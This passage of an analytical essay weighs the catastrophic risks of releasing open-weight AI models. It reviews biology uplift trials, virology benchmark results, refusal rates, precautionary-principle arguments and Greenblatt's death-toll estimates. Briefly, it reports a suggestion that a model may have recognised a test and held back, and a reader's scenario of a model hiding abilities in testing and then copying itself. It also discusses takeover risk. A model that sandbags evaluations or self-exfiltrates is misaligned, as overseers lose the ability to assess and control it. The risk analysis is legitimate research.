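But the harm from a contagious disease can jump suddenly as attackers improve. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, a single case leads to about ten cases in all and the outbreak dies out. At 1.1, it can keep growing until something stops it. Failed attempts may also go unnoticed or look like natural illness. Open models make an early warning even less likely, because if the attacker ran one at home, no company has a record of the conversation and investigators may never learn that AI was involved.

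Hacking fits Alexander's assumption much better, because the harm has grown and there has been time to see it growing. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month without much visible change. Then a wave of critical vulnerabilities arrived, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

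**Governments react in time.** The US government can act quickly on a small warning. According to Anthropic, the June order followed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. But that order concerned closed models from one American company, which could comply the same evening.

The response to open models has been slower. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) recounts that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools in October, when GLM-5.3 was already available to download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Neither government was responding to a mass-casualty attack, which would surely prompt a stronger reaction than a run of software flaws. But Alexander's theory predicts that modest disasters will be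 enough to bring about a ban, and by late October they had not done so.

Closed models could provide an earlier warning, since they reach dangerous abilities first. Alexander puts their lead at about six months. The lead may be shorter in hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model from February. Four months is enough for an emergency order but probably not for a new law, let alone an agreement between the United States and China.

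**A late ban can still help even if people have already downloaded copies.** Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that it could work fairly well, because most users get open models from hosting websites or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that provide these services. A ban would push dangerous models underground, and ordinary businesses would not use them there.

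This is a serious point for the largest models. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But smaller models are easier to run in private, and hardware gets cheaper. Having to operate in secret will also deter someone planning a massacre less than it deters a business, and authorities may be unable to shut down servers abroad.

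In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as a sign that the agencies think it is already too late to keep powerful hacking tools from criminals. Preparation can prevent much of the harm from hacking even when a released model cannot be recalled, but it helps less against a new biological virus.

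A ban after the first attack could still stop developers from publishing anything more dangerous, but attackers would keep the models they had already saved. Alexander's strategy would have worked if those models only doubled an attacker's chances, but the ban would come too late if the models already had much greater abilities that nobody had yet learned to use.

Supporters of open models have their own reason not to rely on a small disaster. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single major misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. A panicked government might well ban harmless models along with the dangerous one, so a developer that tests longer before publishing may also protect everyone else's freedom to publish.

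## What trials show when AI is compared with the internet

Before releasing a model, a developer can test the availability claim, which is that the model adds too little to matter beyond what an attacker can already look up. Researchers give two similar groups the same task, one with the model and the internet and the other with the internet alone. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift for those people on that task.

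Researchers have run several such trials since 2023, with mixed results. AI helps novices a great deal with questions and computer work, but published trials of laboratory work have found a modest benefit at most.

### The first trials

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran a hackathon in which 17 people spent one to three hours asking Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They used both the ordinary version, which nearly always refused, and a version without safeguards, which nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the information an attacker would need, though one person came close. No group used only a search engine, so the hackathon showed how much the safeguards mattered, but not whether Llama 2 helped more than the internet would have.

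The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in 64% of such experiments.

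OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 in early 2024, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Both differences could have been due to chance.

So in early 2024, critics could fairly say that nobody had shown a model to be more useful to an attacker than a search engine. But these trials were too small to rule out an advantage, and they tested models that are now very old.

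### Exams in virology

SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Its questions describe the kind of laboratory problems that virologists learn to solve through experience. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. Transformer reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

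The virologists could search the internet, but they did half as well as the model. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only repeat what anyone can look up. However, the virologists had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and recognising correct statements on a screen is easier than rescuing a failed experiment.

Anyone can now download a model that does this well. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models. On the Virology Capabilities Test questions that don't need images, Beam scored 52% and GLM-5.2 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts. On a newer test about pathogens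 that could serve as weapons, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, against a reference score of 31% for experts.

Reflection AI also measured how often the models refused 398 high-risk biological requests. Three models, including Beam, refused more than 60%. The other ten refused at most 36%, even before anyone had tried to remove their safeguards.

### Novices at a computer

An exam measures what a model knows, but a novice may not know what to ask it or when to believe the answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much models help novices. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks for up to 13 hours at a time. Some used several mid-2025 models as well as the internet, and others used the internet alone.

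The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The novices often did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they overruled good answers or asked poor questions. About 90% of them showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

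The availability claim is false for this kind of work. The control group could use the whole internet and had ample time, but got about 95% of answers wrong.

One of the eight sets complicates this. On a long virology problem, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everybody the key published paper on the problem, and they suspect that this left participants with a source to read rather than one to find. If so, models help elsewhere partly by finding the right source, and someone who already has it needs that help less. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help.

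The trial was also limited because ten people without scientific training answered all the short questions, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Neither problem could plausibly explain a threefold gain in accuracy.

Models can also do some of this work without a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on its tasks, which combine biology with software. In one demonstration, a small OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

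### Novices writing plans

An attacker needs a coherent plan, and several trials have asked participants to write one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

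The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives a similar result for a narrower task, writing laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with non-experts with only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely", which isn't quite right because the 4.7 figure compares odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 34% success rate with AI, or about 3.4 times the internet group's rate. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of success rates only when success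 is rare.

Not every planning trial found such a gain. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using either a search engine or an unreleased model. The 139 participants in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They planned for an imaginary attacker, a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts who didn't know which plans had used AI found no material uplift in biology. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards to address it before releasing the model more widely.

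A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who used AI to revise a plan they had already written. On the experts' estimate of the chance of mass casualties, a tenth of the scale is ten percentage points. A model that raised that chance from 1% to 9% would therefore have shown no material uplift on this measure, although an attacker would be nine times as likely to succeed.

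A threshold like that makes sense for a company that doesn't want to react to noise, but it is far too coarse for the tail-risk argument, in which an increase of one in 1,000 can be decisive. The result counts against the idea that any strong model turns a student into a competent attacker. The experts' lowest average rating of the chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. They were judging written plans, which nobody can check by carrying them out.

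Reflection AI ran its own planning trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert graded the results. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, and the other nine averaged about 1.1.

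The company concluded that neither model offers material help to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion because no group used the internet alone. A plan that scores 56 might still fail in a laboratory, but the tail-risk argument is about exceptional people, and a median of zero doesn't show how they would perform.

Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 to find out what Beam would add to the open models people could already download. That is a legitimate way to measure marginal risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the last open one, small increases can accumulate without anyone objecting. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth, the chance after the tenth would be about six times what it was before the first.

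### Novices in a laboratory

Only a laboratory trial can show whether better answers and plans lead to better experiments. The earliest trials were tiny, including one Anthropic ran in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no uplift from AI, and all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

The next year, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a routine experiment with harmless bacteria to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with an OpenAI model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance would give the AI group at least that big a lead about one time in four even if the model made no difference. Staff also helped participants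 who got stuck, which would tend to hide any effect.

The largest trial by far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The companies' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

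Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. These results don't support the expectation that a chatbot would turn a beginner into a virologist.

The other results were somewhat better for AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the share of people reaching each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

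*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is about as much confidence as the result supports. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but few people in either group did. As a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

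The critics' best evidence is that, in the setting that most resembles an attacker's work, a model helped people finish their tasks no more often than the internet did. Participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

But about one in 15 beginners in the trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet to guide them. The barrier was therefore lower than critics imply when they say, as they often do, that published knowledge is harmless because laboratory skill takes years to learn. The beginners worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, so they were still a long way from making a weapon.

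The British government has hinted at stronger results. Transformer reported that the AI Security Institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to AI. The institute's public report doesn't include those results, so outsiders can't tell how novices with only the internet would have done.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the trials that had an internet-only group and used models from late 2024 or after.

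| Task | Participants | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions and computer tasks | 57 novices | Accuracy of about 17%, against 5% |
| Written instructions for recovering a virus | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of feasible instructions |
| Complete plan for a biological attack | 139 people with a little biology | No gain large enough to count as material |
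| Routine experiment with bacteria | 10 novices | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Core tasks in making a virus | 153 novices | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

The gains are largest when the answer is text. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern across generations of models, which help a great deal with information, substantially with design, and to a small and uncertain degree with the whole process of making a weapon. A beginner can learn from a model what healthy cells look like, but still has to examine cells under a microscope and judge whether they are healthy.

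It also matters who uses the models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. In one of their tasks, the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, which an experienced biologist might have caught. People who used the models more did no better. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

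Trained people may gain more from a model than untrained people do. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists' average gain was over three times the students', though both gains were uncertain. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those who had the model's help earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. The laboratory trials described here all used novices. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about untrained people. Far fewer people have such training, so uplift for experts would create quite different risks from uplift for novices.

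The summer 2025 trial also used models that are now outdated. Participants didn't get GPT-5 until the last two weeks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. It is evidence about what a beginner could do with a chatbot in mid-2025, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model in December 2026 needs to know what a beginner could do with that model.

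Newer models don't always do better in trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that measured uplift dipped with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper suggests that the model may really have been less helpful, or that it may have recognised the test and given less help than it could.

### What a trial cannot detect

Even a perfect trial of the newest model would have trouble detecting rare events. Suppose that novices with only the internet have no chance of making a dangerous virus, and that a model raises the chance to one in 1,000. If 77 people tried with the model, the number who had AI in the Massachusetts trial, the probability that they all failed would be 0.999⁷⁷, or about 93%, compared with 100% if the model were useless.

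So the researchers would probably see no successes whether or not the model was dangerous. Someone who had put the chance that it was dangerous at 50% should lower that estimate only to 48% after eight weeks of laboratory work without a success.

A trial large enough to detect rare successes would be impractical. Suppose novices had a one in 2,000 chance of success without the model and a one in 1,000 chance with it. The trial would need about 3,000 people using the model to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

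An effect this small could still matter a great deal. If 100 people made a serious attempt, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. If a success caused a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected number of deaths would be close to a million. A null result is therefore far too weak to show that the tail risk is negligible.

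The calculation doesn't show that the effect exists, and no trial could rule out a one in 1,000 effect from a microbiology textbook either. If defenders of the tail-risk argument say only that the trials can't exclude such an effect, their reasoning applies equally to the library, as the critics charge. To justify treating the model differently, they need positive evidence of uplift. The question and planning trials provide some, but the laboratory trials have so far provided very little.

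Researchers can learn more by measuring the separate stages of an attack, which people complete often enough to count, and combining the results. But small uncertainties about each stage become large when the results are multiplied. If the 1.42-fold gain from the Massachusetts trial applied at each of five independent stages, AI would make a novice almost six times as likely to complete all five. The plausible range for that gain runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so over five stages AI could cut the chance to about a fifth or raise it more than 120-fold. The trial found no gain when it directly counted the people who finished all three core tasks, which is a reason to distrust the larger figures.

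Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and trials will always be too small. They want researchers to record in detail where people get stuck and how the AI helps them continue. Those records would help developers decide which kinds of help to block, but they wouldn't provide the value of Δp, the added probability of catastrophe, that the tail-risk argument requires.

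Another approach is to make forecasts that events could prove wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and co-authors published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine such forecasts about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Committing to predictions makes it harder for either side to claim afterwards that the event fitted its view. But predictions about how an attack may occur provide little evidence of how likely one is, and nobody can score them until it has happened, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to publish a model now.

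## When restriction and release both risk catastrophe

We can't determine from trials or forecasts how much a release adds to the probability of catastrophe, so some people think a developer should err on the side of caution. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before anyone has proven it. Its supporters often cite asbestos, which regulators tolerated until scientists had established its link with lung disease, too late to prevent much of the harm. For open weights, the principle seems to imply that a developer should withhold a powerful model until somebody shows that it is safe. Long before language models existed, critics objected that a strong version of the principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself.

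### A rule that forbids its own remedy

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the two best-known versions of the precautionary principle. Under the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on the stronger Wingspread statement in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

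Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a developer could not defend a release merely by observing that nobody has proved the model dangerous. But Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, note that people who take no precautions still comply with it, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A developer could therefore release any model and comply by saying that the benefits justified it.

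The Wingspread version demands more, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that it defeats itself. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) pointed out that precautions create dangers of their own. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) concluded that a strong principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates", and that people find guidance in it only by ignoring some risks. For example, if a developer withholds a model, a laboratory may lack the tool it needs to design a treatment in the next natural pandemic. That is also an unproven threat of mass death, so the principle forbids both publishing the model and withholding it.

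The philosopher Neil Manson reached a similar result by comparing precautionary reasoning to Pascal's wager. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he breaks every precautionary principle into three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much anyone must know about it, and what to do in response. His "catastrophe principle" applies to catastrophic harms and requires only that they be possible. Pascal similarly argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is reason enough to believe in God. The traditional objection is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear, which would make belief as risky as unbelief. Manson argued that any precaution might likewise lead to a catastrophe in the long run.

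In a Pascal's mugging, one far-fetched possibility determines the choice, but here every option carries far-fetched possibilities, so the rule gives no guidance. This objection is also broader than the comparison with textbooks, because a rule that prohibited only textbooks would still leave people something they could do.

The six-step tail-risk argument avoids this trap if its defender counts everything. Suppose that publishing a model adds Δp to the probability of a catastrophe that would kill H people, but takes Δq off the probability of a different one that would kill K. If B now stands for the ordinary benefits, publishing is worthwhile when

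B + Δq × K > Δp × H.

This comparison has an answer even when nobody knows it. A defender who leaves out Δq × K and B and asks only whether the model might contribute to a disaster is again relying on Manson's catastrophe principle.

### Realistic threats and little to lose

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner repairs the principle by limiting when it applies. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why maximin shouldn't be followed everywhere. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

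Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, the people choosing care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the threat is realistic. Buying insurance fits these conditions quite well.

The last condition rules out Manson's imaginary catastrophes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others have called it the "anti-paranoia requirement". A pandemic started with a copy of a known virus is realistic enough to meet it.

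Most open models don't meet Gardiner's condition about gains, because hospitals, businesses and researchers care a good deal about what a general model offers. Students care about libraries in the same way, so his rule doesn't require withholding either. The rule could apply to a specialised model for designing viruses if vetted scientists could use it through a closed service, because publishing the weights would then add little to legitimate research.

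Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions pick out only easy decisions, on which many rival rules agree. The conditions don't help with models that are both very useful and possibly dangerous, which are the ones people argue about. The rule also needs a cautious option with an acceptable worst case, and there is no such option if withholding a model could itself end in catastrophe.

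The law professor Matthew Tokson nonetheless thinks maximin suits AI. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replied that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He is right that missing numbers don't justify doing nothing. But he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for the most capable models, and safety requirements burden users much less than losing a model altogether. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified where the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms.

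Sunstein has since moved partway towards maximin. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he considers cases where nobody can assign probabilities, and finds it tempting to eliminate the worst case. But he sees serious problems if doing so would impose high costs, give up large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. Withholding a very capable general model might do all three.

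### Consistency and proportion

Another repair is to ignore threats until a minimum of scientific evidence supports them. Steel explains that this isn't enough, because the contradiction returns once the harms of the precaution meet the same standard. Exempting very small risks also has problems. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* shows that without such an exemption, even the slightest increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. But it also shows that the two kinds of exemption it considers each break a condition that a good rule should satisfy.

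Steel's solution is to use a version of the principle only if it doesn't also recommend against the precaution it calls for, a requirement he names consistency. Among the precautions that pass, people should choose the least costly, which he calls efficiency. Consistency and efficiency together make up what he means by proportionality. He adds that nobody may use uncertainty as a reason to delay endlessly.

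To apply this, one first chooses a safety target and then looks for the weakest evidence requirement that gives consistent advice. Suppose the target is to prevent any disaster that kills ten million people, such as an artificial pandemic. If a mere possibility counts as evidence, the rule forbids both publishing a model and withholding it, so it is useless. A stricter version might require scientific evidence that an act raises the probability of such a disaster. Releasing a model that outperforms virologists on practical questions, rarely refuses, and helps novices write better plans would arguably meet this requirement. If there are only conjectures about disasters from withholding the model, the rule consistently recommends a precaution against release.

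Removing virology from the training data, or checking DNA orders more strictly, is a better precaution than withholding the model if it meets the same target more efficiently. A microbiology textbook stays in print because nobody has evidence that one more textbook makes a pandemic more likely.

Steel's repair works only when the evidence on one side is better. If researchers found equally good evidence that withholding the model and releasing it would each lead to disaster, people could not use any version of the rule to choose between them and would have to decide on some other basis.

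Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* argues that climate change could be a catastrophe but that a carbon tax would not be, since it would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of global output by 2050. Manson, who reviewed the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, was not satisfied and asked how anyone is supposed to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The same difficulty arises when people compare a pandemic with the concentration of power in a few AI companies.

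He also complained that Steel's approach would count harms two or three times, because cautious scientists would report to cautious regulators applying a cautious rule. If a model's testers, its developer and a government each doubled the estimated risk to be safe, the final figure would be eight times too high.

### What withholding models might cause

Howard made the most dramatic case that restriction is itself a catastrophic risk. Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next model faster, while customers can use it only in the ways the company's service allows. He argued that this advantage would compound until a few groups were more powerful than any state. He expected outsiders to try to get the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft, which would put scrupulous people at a disadvantage. He thought an imbalance of power this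 severe could destroy society.

Howard was writing about a licensing system for all the most capable models, and his fear applies much more to such a system than to one developer's decision. As long as Moonshot, Z.ai and others publish strong models, another company doesn't gain a monopoly by keeping its weights private. Both sides of the comparison have to cover the same decision, so it is a mistake to weigh the danger of a world without open models against the danger of one release, or to blame one release for everything that open models might do.

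According to Xinhua, the industry letter of July 2026 warned that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. This happened on a small scale when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June. An outage would become a catastrophe only if something like a country's hospitals or power grid depended on one supplier. A second closed supplier would protect against that almost as well as an open model, unless a government shut down both suppliers at once.

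Withholding weights may also slow research on AI safety, as Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. Researchers outside the AI companies need the weights to retrain a model however they like, to work with a version that doesn't refuse requests and to examine what happens inside it. A reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the full weights of V3 and R1, two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones without slowing safety research much. Others replied that people did use models of 70 billion weights and would probably move on to bigger ones. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers better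 access to closed models.

### Why disease is harder to defend against than hacking

Defenders sometimes need open models too, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to analyse attack code. How much wide access helps them depends on how defence works in their field.

A software company that finds a flaw can often write a fix and send it to every customer within days, and AI speeds up both steps. Millions of organisations have their own software to check, far too many for an AI developer to vet one by one before granting access. Wide access to AI may therefore help defenders more than attackers in computer security, provided that people install the fixes in time.

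Amodei's doubts about biology rest on how long defence takes. His example in Anthropic's July statement was Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. AI can speed up only some of that work. Suppose, for illustration, that a vaccine takes one month to design, six to test, and twelve to make and distribute. A model that cuts the design time to a day shortens the whole response from 19 months to about 18.

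Attackers also have slow physical work to do, and the laboratory trials suggest that models had not sped it up much for novices by 2025. But an attacker has to succeed only once, in one laboratory, while defenders have to get a vaccine to hundreds of millions of people.

Screening DNA orders is a quicker defence than developing vaccines. Greenblatt thinks that better screening, with serious identity checks on customers, could eliminate most of the risk from models that only help amateurs. It would not be enough once models can help invent new weapons. Screening doesn't depend on open weights, and the specialists who run it, and those who design vaccines, are few enough that a developer could vet them and give them fuller access to a closed model. Howard argued that broad access brings in people with a wider range of expertise, as it has in computer security. But an outsider can often test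 a good security idea on a laptop, while a good idea for a vaccine still needs a clinical trial and a factory.

The tests Amodei wants before release can show what a model can do, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population, so they will answer only part of the question.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Few people have put figures on both sides, but Greenblatt did in 2025. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt thought that open models that could do this would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. He put the expected toll at around 100,000 deaths a year, with a lot of uncertainty.

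An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would cause only 30,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). To reach 100,000 with the same kind of pandemic, the increase would need to be about 0.33 points, which is too large to call "somewhat" higher. The rest may come from pandemics much worse than Covid, since Greenblatt stresses that a few extreme events account for much of the risk. If nine in ten of the added pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million, the average would be 97 million, and a 0.1-point increase would cause 97,000 deaths a year. He doesn't show his working, so this is only one way to reconcile the figures.

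The table shows the expected deaths per year for different inputs.

| Added yearly chance of a pandemic | 10 million deaths | 30 million deaths | 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 points | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.33 points | 33,000 | 99,000 | 330,000 |
| 1 point | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, and existing evidence can't narrow the range much. Greenblatt says a lot depends on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. If there is one serious attempt every ten years, and a model raises its chance of success by one percentage point, the risk of a successful attack rises by 0.1 points a year. If a widely publicized attack inspired imitators, as mass shootings do, there might be an attempt every year, and the same model would add one point a year.

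Some readers of the post disagreed with the 0.1% figure, including one who thought it was too low. Another recalled security expert Bruce Schneier's contest for ideas on how to do enormous damage with few resources, and observed that terrorists don't seem to carry out such plots. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are rare, but thought nobody could be confident there wouldn't be a few slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his.

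His estimate covers a whole class of models. It compares a world where such models are open with one where none are and closed models have good safeguards. The first developer to publish one would be responsible for much of the added risk, while the tenth would add far less unless its model were considerably more capable.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At 100,000 deaths a year, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion. He estimates that to offset this, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as closed services, and he doubts that it would. At 30,000 deaths, the loss would be $30 billion to $300 billion, and it is easier to imagine open release offsetting the lower end of that range.

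If that were all, Greenblatt would consider such releases harmful. He still thinks they are probably beneficial on balance because he is more worried about AI takeover. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from takeover and other causes. He thinks open models reduce the risk of takeover through safety research and public awareness.

Even a tiny reduction in the expected death toll from AI would offset the deaths caused by open models. If that toll is 20% of eight billion people, it is 1.6 billion deaths. Five years of open models, at 100,000 deaths a year, would cause 500,000 deaths. Open models would offset these if they lowered the expected toll by one part in 3,200, from 20% of humanity to about 19.994%.

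This is a tail-risk argument for release, and it has the same weakness that critics find in the tail-risk argument against release. Nobody can measure a change of one part in 3,200, or tell whether it is an increase or a decrease. Greenblatt admits that open models also help people outside the big companies build more capable AI, which he thinks is probably bad. More speculatively, open models could cut the big companies' revenue and slow them down. A reader suggested that a dangerous model could hide its abilities during testing and then spread copies of itself once its weights were public. If the harmful effects slightly outweighed the helpful ones, open models would cause deaths through both pandemics and takeover.

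Greenblatt won't campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain benefit, but he advises people who mainly fear takeover not to campaign against them either. He would consider it an aggressive act for a company to publish such a model, at least unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He thinks any company that does publish one should at least filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third.

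He thinks open weights will probably become bad once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves, obtain resources and adapt without human help. Publication could then increase the risk of takeover, reversing the main benefit in his calculation. He thinks releasing models that greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons would probably be bad too, though he is less sure about those. Even with today's models, he wouldn't think the deaths worth accepting if he expected companies and governments to handle future risks reasonably well.

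### Do the risks cancel out?

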